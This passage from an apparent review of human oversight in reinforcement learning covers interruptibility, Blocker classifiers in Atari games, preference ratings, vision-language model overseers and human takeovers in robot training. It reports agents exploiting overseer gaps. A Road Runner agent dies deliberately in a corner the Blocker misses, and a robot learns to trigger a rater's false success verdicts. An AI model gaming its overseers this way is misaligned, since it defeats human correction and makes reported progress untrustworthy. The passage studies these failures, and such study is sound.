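The assumption about β limits the overseer's largest error anywhere, not the average error. This is a problem for novel solutions, because an overseer may badly undervalue an action because it is new. Someone who thinks a robot on its back is worthless has a large β. The theorem protects good actions only from small misjudgements, so it no longer protects the elbow-walking gait described earlier.

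Extra rewards raise a related problem, because an agent may collect them repeatedly by going in circles. Abel and colleagues' framework also covers a known way to prevent this. The overseer assigns each state a score φ and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent then earns a bonus for moving towards the socket and loses it again for moving away. Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by circling and the best policy stays the same. Leike and colleagues note that the reward in their version of the boat race does not have this form.

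### Asking for help when errors are permanent

Pruning requires an overseer at every step, and the proofs about interruption require that the agent can recover from its errors. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops both requirements. The agent decides when to ask a mentor, who then shows what they would do. Each step carries some chance of irreparable harm, and the aim is to get through all the steps nearly as safely as the mentor would, while asking for help on an ever smaller share of them.

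Their first result is that this is impossible in general. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections in which the safe action may differ, so an answer about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong there about half the time, or some 450,000 times in all. At the highest risk the construction allows, an average of one wrong guess in 40,000 leads to disaster. The agent's chance of avoiding disaster is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

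Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, called local generalisation, is that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between them. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent can then mostly follow a learned policy and ask the mentor only when the current input is far from every earlier input for which it asked and the mentor chose the action it is about to take. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and how often it asks fall towards zero.

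*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. In its example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes them, but a mentor can tell it which is which. Under similar assumptions, the paper's agent earns an average reward that approaches the mentor's, while asking for help less and less often.

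The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. If we ignore constant factors, an agent taking a million steps would ask a question on about 3% of them if n is 1 and on about 53% if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

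Both papers measure the agent's performance against the mentor's, so an agent that never improves on the mentor still satisfies the theorems. Plaut and colleagues cite a stronger 2019 result by Kosoy for environments with finitely many states. In that result, the agent can eventually reach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. This guarantee also doesn't cover solutions that the mentor would never try.

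### From tables to neural networks

Q-learning's indifference to interruptions depends on storing values in a table, where each entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that state. A robot that sees through cameras almost never meets the same state twice, so it needs a network that generalises from one state to another. Forced actions can then change the network's estimates for actions that nobody forced. An action that the overseer always blocks no longer keeps its starting value, because the network estimates its value from similar cases. That estimate may reveal a good solution that a table would have missed, or it may be badly wrong and stay uncorrected because the agent never gets to try the action. In robot experiments, takeovers distort value estimates.

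Common improvements to the algorithms can also undo the guarantee. Leike and colleagues used Rainbow, an off-policy agent with a neural network, but switched off multi-step returns, which add up the rewards of several real steps before using an estimate for the rest. With three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, as an on-policy agent would. The two-state example shows why. If the overseer interrupts half the time, the forced reward of 0 enters the sum directly and lowers the three-step target for a in the first state from 2 to an average of at most 1.75.

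The proofs do not cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a task with three options worth 1, 0 and −1, in which the override made the agent's favourite options the least likely. The evolution strategy adapted and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning ignored the override and earned −0.46, and REINFORCE earned even less, −0.54.

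*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies something like the Sarsa repair to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. A supervisor sometimes takes control of a simulated aircraft during training. The policy network receives a signal that an override is under way and keeps proposing actions, but the training program leaves those steps out of the policy's updates. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted stretches from the data is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if an overseer stops only the attempts that are going badly, the remaining data will make a risky route look safe.

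Pruning has a similar problem with scale. Abel and colleagues explain that in a small world, the overseer can stop watching once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action and the program has stored each one. With a vast number of states, a classifier has to recognise catastrophic actions it has never seen. The agent also keeps changing as it learns, so the classifier faces situations unlike those it was trained on. The overseer may also have to act well before the danger, because a fast car can't brake at the last second as a slow one can.

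The theorems about asking for help assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a state is. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a neural network can do this in the platform game CoinRun. An agent was trained with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The coin was then moved, and the agent could ask an expert program for help. Asking when it was unsure of its next action improved the agent's results, but it mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random moments worked better, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged unusual observations.

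To see how much the timing could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained separate programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. These did far better than every other method. A program given the game's image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. From this, they suggested that the agent's network had never learned to represent the coin, since running right was enough to earn the reward in training.

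## Experiments in games: blocking bad actions and rating behaviour during training

A classifier that takes over from a human overseer has to judge actions the person never saw. Saunders and colleagues tested how well this works in the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. Two of the researchers acted as overseers. In each game they watched a new agent for about four and a half hours and blocked its catastrophic actions. They then trained a classifier, called a Blocker, on their decisions, and it oversaw the rest of the training.

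The researchers define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even from a beginner. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe in the games.

| Game | Invented catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result |
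|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Always "up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same movement without the shot | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Another action of the agent's choice | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

The agent can avoid all of these at the last moment. In Pong, for example, it only has to move the paddle up just before entering the forbidden zone, so the overseers needed no skill at the game. Blocking the final action may not stop the agent from losing a point, however, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past.

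Having the researchers act as overseers also helped. They knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe because they had made the rules, but they still mislabelled some frames. A hired overseer with vaguer instructions would probably have made more mistakes.

### From the person to the Blocker

While the researchers watched, the game ran slowly enough for them to react. The program stored each picture, the action the agent proposed and whether a person blocked it. A neural network, called the Blocker, then learned to predict the blocking decisions from the picture and the action. The game then resumed at normal speed, and the Blocker oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

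The network gives every proposed action a score from 0 to 1, and the Blocker stops any action that scores above a threshold. Because letting one catastrophe through is worse than blocking many harmless moves, Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks a lot, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. This is a sensible way to avoid catastrophes, but the threshold stops rising as soon as the agent can make progress, so moves that only resemble a catastrophe may stay forbidden, and some of them might have been good.

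Ideally, the Blocker would also learn which safe action the person would substitute, but the researchers fixed the replacements in advance for Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the agent took a penalty and chose again until it picked an action the Blocker accepted. The Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest score so that the agent had at least one move.

An agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, agents overseen first by a person and then by the Blocker caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also caught every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by agents that had played no part in its training, including one that used a different learning algorithm and one that the researchers had trained to seek out the zone.

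The Road Runner result is less impressive. The death rate was fifty times lower than without oversight, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames (0.0001 deaths per frame). The short conference version that Saunders and colleagues published in 2018 omits this game and reports only the two successes.

### Why a penalty was not enough

The comparison agent also began under human blocking. Afterwards, nobody blocked its actions, but it received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the games.

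Saunders and colleagues investigated these relapses in Pong by counting how often the blocked agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone. The relapses could have been due to chance, because the agent samples its actions from the probabilities in its policy, or to forgetting. To separate the two causes, the researchers tested the agent when it always took its most probable action, when its learning was switched off, and with both changes at once.

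| How the agent picks actions | Learning | Attempts per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | On | 1.2 |
| Always the most probable | On | 7.9 |
| At random, by probability | Off | 0.3 |
| Always the most probable | Off | 0 |

Randomness can't be the main cause of the attempts, since removing it made them more frequent. They became rarer only when learning stopped. In an agent that had mastered Pong but was still learning, the probability of attempting the forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3.

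An agent that avoids the zone stops collecting examples of what happens there. This would do no harm if the agent stored its values in a table, but in a neural network each update can change what the agent would do in situations it no longer meets. The penalised agent therefore had to cause a catastrophe in the zone now and then to relearn to avoid it.

The Blocker retains what it learned because its training is over, but it has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning. Once the agent's training ends, it may not need the Blocker, at least in a game as simple as Pong, where the frozen agent that always took its most probable action never attempted a bad action.

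The Space Invaders comparison is a weaker test of penalties because the training program reduced every reward to +1 or −1. The penalty for a catastrophe was therefore no larger than the reward for one successful shot.

Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking slowed learning, though it could have, since it makes the game respond oddly to the agent's choices. The blocked agents' average reward rose faster than the penalised agents' and ended higher. But these averages appear to include the penalties, because in Space Invaders they run far below zero although the game never takes points away. An agent that attempted fewer catastrophes would therefore score better even if it shot no more invaders. The researchers plot only catastrophes for the agent without oversight, so the experiment can't show whether blocking made the agents learn the games faster than they would have alone.

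### The Road Runner exploit

In Road Runner, a bird earns points by eating seed and knocking out the coyote that chases it. Surviving Level 1 is easy because the bird only has to keep running. Agents nevertheless learn to die there on purpose, a degenerate solution that no human player would get stuck in. Dying at the right moment sends the agent back to repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

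A Blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would have removed the exploit. An early version seemed to do this, and deaths were rare for most of the run. But after 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers watched videos and found the agent running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The bird looks different at the top of the screen, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to stop it.

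The Blocker had learned from about 20,000 labelled frames, or one for every 800 that the agent had played by then. All of them came from the first hours, when the agent was still a beginner. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in these labels and trained the Blocker again. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

The Blocker's average accuracy had little to do with the failure. The death rate had spiked several times earlier in the run, but the agent's reward fell during those spikes, and they passed. In the corner, dying raised the reward, so the agent kept going back. Training thus finds the Blocker's mistakes and reinforces the ones that raise the reward. A Blocker that misses one catastrophe in a thousand on stored data could miss nearly all of them once the agent finds a rewarding one that the Blocker doesn't catch and keeps repeating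 it.

Correcting the labels closed one gap, but the Blocker could still have had others. Agents in preliminary experiments had already found different gaps in an even earlier Blocker. The perfect record in Pong doesn't rule out gaps either. Entering the forbidden zone earns nothing in that game, so ordinary agents had no incentive to find a way past the Blocker.

Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour changes. Someone would then have been watching when the bird moved into the corner, but only if a session fell at the right time. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all of the training would take 125 hours instead of four.

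### What the blocked agents did not try

Blocking had the side effect of reducing exploration in Space Invaders. The agent starts at the left of the screen. After the overseers blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it predicted no penalty, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. This resembles the two-state example in which interruptions keep an agent in the first state, but here the agent probably stayed because of the penalties rather than the forced actions.

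The researchers needed examples of the agent shooting at all three barriers, so they noticed when it stayed in a corner. They estimated that waiting for these examples would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. An overseer who wanted only to prevent catastrophes would have had no reason to do this, since an agent that stays in a corner looks safe.

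The rule against shooting barriers also forbids a known tactic that Saunders and colleagues mention in a footnote, in which a player shoots a narrow slit through a barrier and attacks from behind it. They report that their type of agent did not appear to use this tactic, and that blocking it did not harm performance.

The footnote settles little, because an agent that had not discovered the slit after a few million frames might have done so later, and no blocked agent could discover it. The researchers could name the lost tactic only because people already knew it. If the rule had also excluded a tactic that no player had thought of, the results would have looked the same.

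### Rating clips while training continues

A veto gives the agent little information about what to do instead. Christiano and colleagues used human judgement to supply the whole reward in the experiments that introduced the clip comparisons described earlier. They blacked out the game's score on the screen so that the agent never saw it.

The people comparing clips were mostly contractors, who received a sentence or two of instructions per task. For the games, they first had to play for five minutes. They then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. They could also call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

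In eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each. Every comparison showed two 25-step clips, so people saw about 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or roughly 0.5 per cent.

Agents trained on people's comparisons usually did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of comparisons from a program that knew the true score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because such short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score. The agent trained on the real score rarely overtook another car by chance, while people gave credit for any progress towards passing one. Each human result comes from a single run,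 so small differences are weak evidence.

The method can also teach behaviour for which no score exists. From 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. A different simulated robot learned to run on one leg. A third agent learned to stay level with the other cars in Enduro, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The researchers made the comparisons for all three themselves.

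In a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, contractors had to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and only then consider its speed. This hint about how to move helped so much that the agent learned markedly better from people's comparisons than from the program's. But the same instruction also ruled out a class of gaits. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, for example, would have lost almost every such comparison.

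The timing of the comparisons matters as well as their number. In the games, people compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent at the start, and the rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, to about half its initial level after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes played the endless volleys described earlier. Early clips show only an untrained agent's play, so the predicted reward captured only part of the real goal, and the agent then maximised that part.

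The Road Runner Blocker failed in much the same way, since its labels also came from the start of training. Both cases suggest that a few hours of human attention are more useful when spread over the run. But nobody repeated the Road Runner experiment with the same hours spread out, so this is unproven for blocking.

Ratings can't replace a veto where an action does real damage, because the agent has already acted by the time anyone sees the clip. Short clips also hide some faults. Contractors had instructions to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there. Any two seconds of an endless volley look like competent Pong, and a clip of the circling boat might have looked competent too.

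*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) kept the comparisons during training and, from the start, also gave the agent recordings of a person playing. Ratings of this kind later became a standard part of training chatbots.

### Looking ahead in a learned model

Blocking at the last moment fails when the agent can't stop in time. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with a program that learns from experience to predict the consequences of the agent's actions. Before each move, the program simulates the agent's current policy for up to ten steps, and a Blocker rates how dangerous the predicted states are. If it rates any of them too dangerous, a planner takes over and searches for a safe sequence of actions.

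The simplest test was a puck that had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. In one version the puck could stop immediately, while in the other it needed about 12 steps to stop, because its top speed was 0.025 and its speed could change by at most 0.002 per step. The original blocking scheme prevented collisions in the first version but not in the second. The new system almost eliminated them in both. In tests with a simulated robot arm and in two tasks with a four-legged walker, the new system had fewer collisions than the original scheme but did not eliminate them.

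This also makes the overseer's job easier, because they only have to label contact with an obstacle and the program determines when to brake. Labelling took about three hours for the puck and the arm, and five for the walker. To collect enough examples, Xu and colleagues started some episodes near the obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so the agent would not learn to avoid it. This is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable with a real machine.

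The experiments also tested the effect of an overly cautious overseer. The system gives the agent a penalty that grows with the predicted danger and rises much faster above a set threshold. Lowering that threshold makes the agent treat a wider area as dangerous. Beyond a certain point, lowering it further prevented no more collisions but slowed learning considerably, because the agent had less room to move and had to find a more roundabout policy.

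Xu and colleagues reduced forgetting by storing dangerous and safe experiences separately and drawing equally from both. When they added the same separate memories to the original scheme, it had fewer collisions than an agent with neither blocking nor separate memories, even where the blocking came too late. This suggests that replaying an agent's old mistakes could do part of what a permanent Blocker does.

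A low number of collisions does not always mean that an agent has learned to avoid them. One comparison agent in the walker task seemed safe for a long time because it had not learned to walk as far as the obstacle. Its collisions rose suddenly once it had learned to walk that far.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, go further by removing the person from the agent's training, arguing that watching an agent continuously would be too great a burden. Their system first learns a simulator of a car-racing game from recordings. A person drives in this simulator for a few minutes and is free to crash. The person then compares clips of that driving, and says which they prefer and whether safety was the reason.

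A preference counts for more when the person gives safety as the reason. In a typical setting, an ordinary preference sets the target probability that the better clip wins at 0.75, and a safety preference raises it to 1. Under the formula for clip comparisons given earlier, a probability of 0.75 requires the better clip's predicted reward to be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference gives a probability of 1, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. In tests with real users, the reasons made the driving safer in the ways people had named, but sometimes worsened performance or other kinds of safety.

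The finished agent plans its moves in the learned simulator, so it needs no trial and error on the real track. But it learns from the recordings and from what one person thought of trying. If a good way of driving appears in neither, the agent is less likely to find it than an agent that explores the track itself.

### Vision-language models as overseers

Researchers have also tried to replace the human overseer with a vision-language model, a program trained on pictures and text. Such models have supplied rewards to agents since at least 2022, when the MineDojo project used one in Minecraft. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as "virtual oracles" that could advise an agent without anyone watching. Their advice need not always be right, since even occasional good suggestions can shorten exploration. That is a reasonable hope for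 advice the agent can ignore, but a veto has to be right more often, as the Road Runner experiment showed.

Speed is one obstacle. *Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small vision-language model to guide an agent in a driving simulator. The model takes much longer to answer than the simulator takes to run a step, so the agent acts without waiting, and the model's suggestion is added to the stored record of that step when it arrives. Training then raises the estimated value of the suggested action above that of the action the agent took. This adjustment weakens as training goes on, because it would otherwise keep inflating the value estimates. The design makes it practical to use the model during training, but a suggestion that arrives after the action can't prevent a collision.

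Other projects use the models as raters. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several of them on 100 pairs of images per task, where guessing would be right half the time. The most consistent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored above 70% on every task. A smaller model reached 90% on two Minecraft tasks, milking a cow and shearing a sheep, but was less reliable on the others. By comparison, the clip experiments assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which implies that about 5% of their answers are wrong. The models tested are older, and current ones may well do better.

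*Preference VLM* (2025) found that labels from the model alone were too unreliable to train on. Filtering out suspicious labels made matters worse, because the filter relied on a reward the program had learned from the same faulty labels. When people supplied some of the comparisons and the researchers adapted the model to those comparisons, the system matched or exceeded earlier results with up to 50% fewer human labels.

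The agent may exploit the rater's mistakes, as it may exploit the Blocker's. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to assemble a nut while a vision-language model judged its success. The model often classified the task as complete too early. The agent learned to trigger these errors, so its predicted reward rose during training although it never completed the task.

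Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added safety scores to the training of simulated cars. The scores came from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, using captions that described good and dangerous driving. With the scores, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest roads but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest. Part of the improvement on the hardest roads may have come from cars that hardly drove, since 28.6% of episodes there had no collisions and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without the scores.

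A second study, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), suggests that the scores did not work by detecting danger. Tetteh and Fleming recorded racing agents that had never received the score, so it could not have influenced their driving. The score fell about 20 steps before a collision, but it fell most when obstacles were far away and hardly at all when they were near. Negating the captions that described safe driving made almost no difference, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect.

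The best explanation is that the score measures how much the picture looks like a racing car on a track. The picture stops looking like that when the car drifts off course, whether or not the car is about to hit anything. The effect also depended on the camera angle. In a separate driving test, a constant number used in place of the model's confidence reduced serious failures about as much as the confidence itself did. Better results during training therefore don't show that an automatic overseer understands what it is overseeing.

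Larger models had trouble judging movement in Atari games like those Saunders and colleagues used. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models from the first half of 2026 and earlier on 20 Atari games, which paused while the model chose its action. The models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and some repeated the same sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen. Conventional reinforcement learning agents, each trained on a single game, were available for 16 of the games and ranked first in 14 of them.

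A poor player could still be a useful overseer, because spotting a bad move is easier than playing well. But misjudging direction would matter for both playing and overseeing. In one of the games, an enemy shot hits the player within about 0.2 seconds of appearing, and an overseer who can't tell where it is heading can't say whether the next action is safe. The test doesn't cover the models released later in 2026.

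The best result for an automatic overseer comes from a system that learned from human interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) added components to a vision-language model and used it to supervise a real robot arm during training. The system steps in when the estimated value of the arm's situation stops rising for a while, and steers the arm towards a promising state from its store of past rescues. Across five tasks, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, while the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. According to the paper, recovery may be less reliable for failures that the stored rescues don't cover, and people still have to handle rare or dangerous ones.

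## Experiments with robots and simulated cars: people taking the controls

A person can pause a video game while deciding whether to block an action, but can't pause a moving car. With physical machines, overseers usually take the controls for a few seconds, which can prevent an accident and shows the agent an alternative action. Some researchers record only that the person stepped in, while others train the agent on every movement the person made.

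### Safety drivers

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, gave what they describe as the first demonstration of a deep reinforcement learning agent driving a real car. The agent chose the steering angle and speed of a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one roof camera, on a 250-metre stretch of road. When the car left its lane and could no longer recover, a safety driver took over. The takeover ended the episode, and the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane while the learning program updated the policy.

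The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, so the total for an episode was the distance covered before the takeover. A takeover had no explicit penalty, but the agent lost everything it could have earned afterwards. With the discount factor of 0.9, future rewards at a steady speed v are worth 10v if nobody intervenes and about 4.1v if the driver takes over after five more steps. In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, the same kind of loss taught a robot to avoid a useful job. Here the researchers wanted the agent to learn from the interruptions, because the interruptions marked real mistakes.

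In a simulator, the agent reliably learned to follow a lane within ten episodes, and on the real road it needed only a handful. The driver's presence limited exploration. The training program added random noise to the agent's steering and speed, and Kendall and colleagues had to balance the noise's usefulness against the driver's comfort. When the noise has a small range, the driver can anticipate it more easily, but the agent tries fewer actions. The driver sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the agent's driving, such as other motorists wanting to use the road, and could then delete the episode and restore the earlier policy.

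This reward depends heavily on the driver's judgement. A safe manoeuvre that alarms the driver ends the episode just as a dangerous one does. The researchers also warn that the agent might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain.

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that can generate an unlimited number of roads. In its method, HACO, a person overrode the agent on about 8,300 of 30,000 training steps, or 28%. The agent received neither the simulator's reward nor its count of safety violations, so it had to learn about danger from the takeovers. The paper compared HACO with safe-learning algorithms that did train on the violation count.

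Li, Peng and Zhou counted violations separately in training and in tests on new roads. A low count in training partly reflects the person's driving, so only the tests, which had no person at the controls, measure what the agent learned.

HACO did badly when another group tried it on a robot arm. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) report that it never pressed a bell, and that it succeeded in only 6% of attempts to push a ball and 4% of attempts to move a sandbag. They attribute this to HACO's lack of a task reward. A modified version of a later method by HACO's developers, which did use the task reward, succeeded in 100% of attempts with the bell, 32% with the ball and 34% with the sandbag.

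### How HIL-SERL learns from a takeover

HIL-SERL combines a task reward with the operator's own movements. The operator first spends about five minutes steering the arm to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples then supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. It is usually right more than 95% of the time. Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task. Training then repeats these steps:

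1. The policy reads the camera images and the arm's own sensors, and typically chooses a movement ten times a second.
2. The operator can take over with the 3D mouse at any moment, and several times in an episode.
3. The system saves the agent's own steps in a store of new experience. It saves the operator's steps there too, and also copies them into the store of demonstrations.
4. A separate program draws half of each training batch from each store. It updates the critic, using the current policy's choice as the next action, and adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.
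5. The program periodically sends the updated policy to the robot.

Drawing equally from the two stores gives the corrections extra weight, because each corrected step is in both stores and the demonstration store is smaller. If there are 32,000 steps of new experience and 4,000 steps in the demonstration store, the program will draw each corrected step nine times as often as one of the agent's own steps.

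However, the agent doesn't have to copy the operator. A correction affects the policy only through the critic, so a clumsy but successful rescue can teach the agent that success is possible from that state and still leave it free to find a quicker way. Luo and colleagues advise operators to intervene often at first, make specific corrections, and otherwise let the robot explore. The robot's low-level controller also limits contact forces, so the operator doesn't have to stop every bad push.

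### What the corrections contributed

Luo and colleagues trained twelve separate skills, including fitting a memory card, assembling shelf panels and passing an object between two arms. Each policy then succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts without help. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, including resets and pauses. Fitting a timing belt over pulleys took six hours.

The main comparison was with imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy the person. Those policies succeeded in 49.7% of attempts on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. On most tasks they had as many training episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. The comparison therefore shows that reinforcement learning makes better use of corrections than imitation does, but not how much the corrections helped.

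The share of steps under human control fell to zero during HIL-SERL training, and the corrections became shorter. But operators planned to intervene less as the policy improved, so the decline partly reflects their decisions. The tests without an operator are better evidence that the agents had become independent.

To find out what the corrections added, the researchers removed them in three tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20.

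| Task | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 100% | 100% |

Corrections clearly helped with the first two tasks, where the robot has to keep adjusting to contact. The test doesn't isolate their effect, though, because the number of demonstrations also changed. It also measures only final success, so it doesn't show how much faster an agent learns with corrections.

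The robot didn't need corrections to flip the object, and they were impractical when it had to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower, because the motion is too fast for a person to steer usefully. It learned the Jenga task in an hour and a quarter from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts.

*Res-HIL* limits training to 20 minutes on an easy peg insertion and 45 minutes on each of four harder tasks, so its results give a closer look at learning speed. Every method compared here keeps an imitation policy fixed and trains a second network to adjust its movements. Without a person, success was 4% on the easy peg and zero on the other tasks, even with 100 demonstrations. With takeovers and only 20 demonstrations, success was 24% on the easy peg, 12% on both a harder peg and fitting a lid, and still zero on two cable tasks. The full Res-HIL method, which also penalises the steps before a takeover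 and trains the second network directly on the person's corrections, reached between 88% and 100% on all five tasks, so most of the gain came from how the program used the takeovers.

HIL-SERL's agents also learned to recover from problems. When the dashboard part jammed, the robot lifted both arms, broke contact and tried again. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the robot's own exploration, although their operators may have made similar corrections.

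The takeovers also narrowed what the robot explored. In the memory-card task, the positions it visited gradually formed a funnel leading to the slot, concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections. The policy could improve on the person's movements within that region, but it would have had little chance of developing a very different route.

### Bad solutions that survived takeovers

The lid task in *Res-HIL* is a rare case where researchers counted a specific bad solution after training with a person in charge. The robot had to insert one edge of a lid into an opening, then the other. Pushing the lid straight through could damage the parts and counted as a failure. HIL-SERL succeeded in 84% of tests, and in every failure the robot had pushed the lid through. The researchers repeated the training three times with very similar results, so each policy did this in about one test in six.

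The operators had instructions to step in when a movement was likely to cause failure or damage. But HIL-SERL does not penalize takeovers, and discounting favors faster successes. If the training reward sometimes counted a pushed-through lid as a success, the agent had a shortcut that brought at least as much reward as the operator's slower example. Res-HIL's agent always used the required sequence in the final tests.

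Mo and colleagues saw a similar problem when a robot had to press a bell from above. Policies trained without their method of learning from human preferences tended to rush towards the bell and move sideways near its surface, which could tip it over. HIL-SERL succeeded at this task 98% of the time, so researchers could not have detected such behaviour from the success rate alone.

### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

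Takeovers can also distort the critic's value estimates. Suppose a plug jams, and the operator frees it and pushes it into the socket. The stored episode contains a jam followed by a success. The value of the movement that caused the jam depends on what the agent would have achieved from there, but the episode doesn't show this because the operator took over. The critic may therefore give the movement the agent would have made next a value close to that of the operator's successful one.

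If the rescue takes 30 steps and the discount factor is 0.98, the operator's first movement has a value of about 0.55. An agent that would have stayed jammed should get a value near 0. If the critic gives the agent the operator's value instead, the movement into the jam gets a value of about 0.53, and the policy learns to repeat it.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on five robot tasks. It compared the critic's estimates for mistakes before a rescue with the discounted reward that followed. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high on every task, by 0.02 to 0.11 on average. The real error was probably larger, because that reward includes successes that depended on the operator.

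#### RLIF

*RLIF* avoids the problem by removing the reward for success. The only signal left is a penalty of −1 before each intervention, so a successful rescue adds nothing to the value of the mistake before it. The agent learns to avoid takeovers and doesn't need to copy the person. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A program that imitated this driver would learn to brake hard, when it would do better to avoid the situation.

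RLIF requires people to recognise mistakes, even if they can't correct them well. To test this, the researchers simulated overseers that acted badly but judged actions using a separate value estimate. The overseers intervened 95% of the time when their own action looked sufficiently better than the agent's, and 5% of the time otherwise. One overseer scored about 20 on a simulated walking task where a good policy scores 100. The agent trained with RLIF scored 103, while an agent that imitated the overseer's corrections scored 12. When equally weak overseers intervened at random, the RLIF agent scored 19.

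*RLIF* also has a theorem about this. Let V\* be the value of the best policy, V_exp the value of the overseer's own behaviour, and V_ref the value of the policy the overseer uses as a standard when judging the agent. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent falls short of V\* by at most

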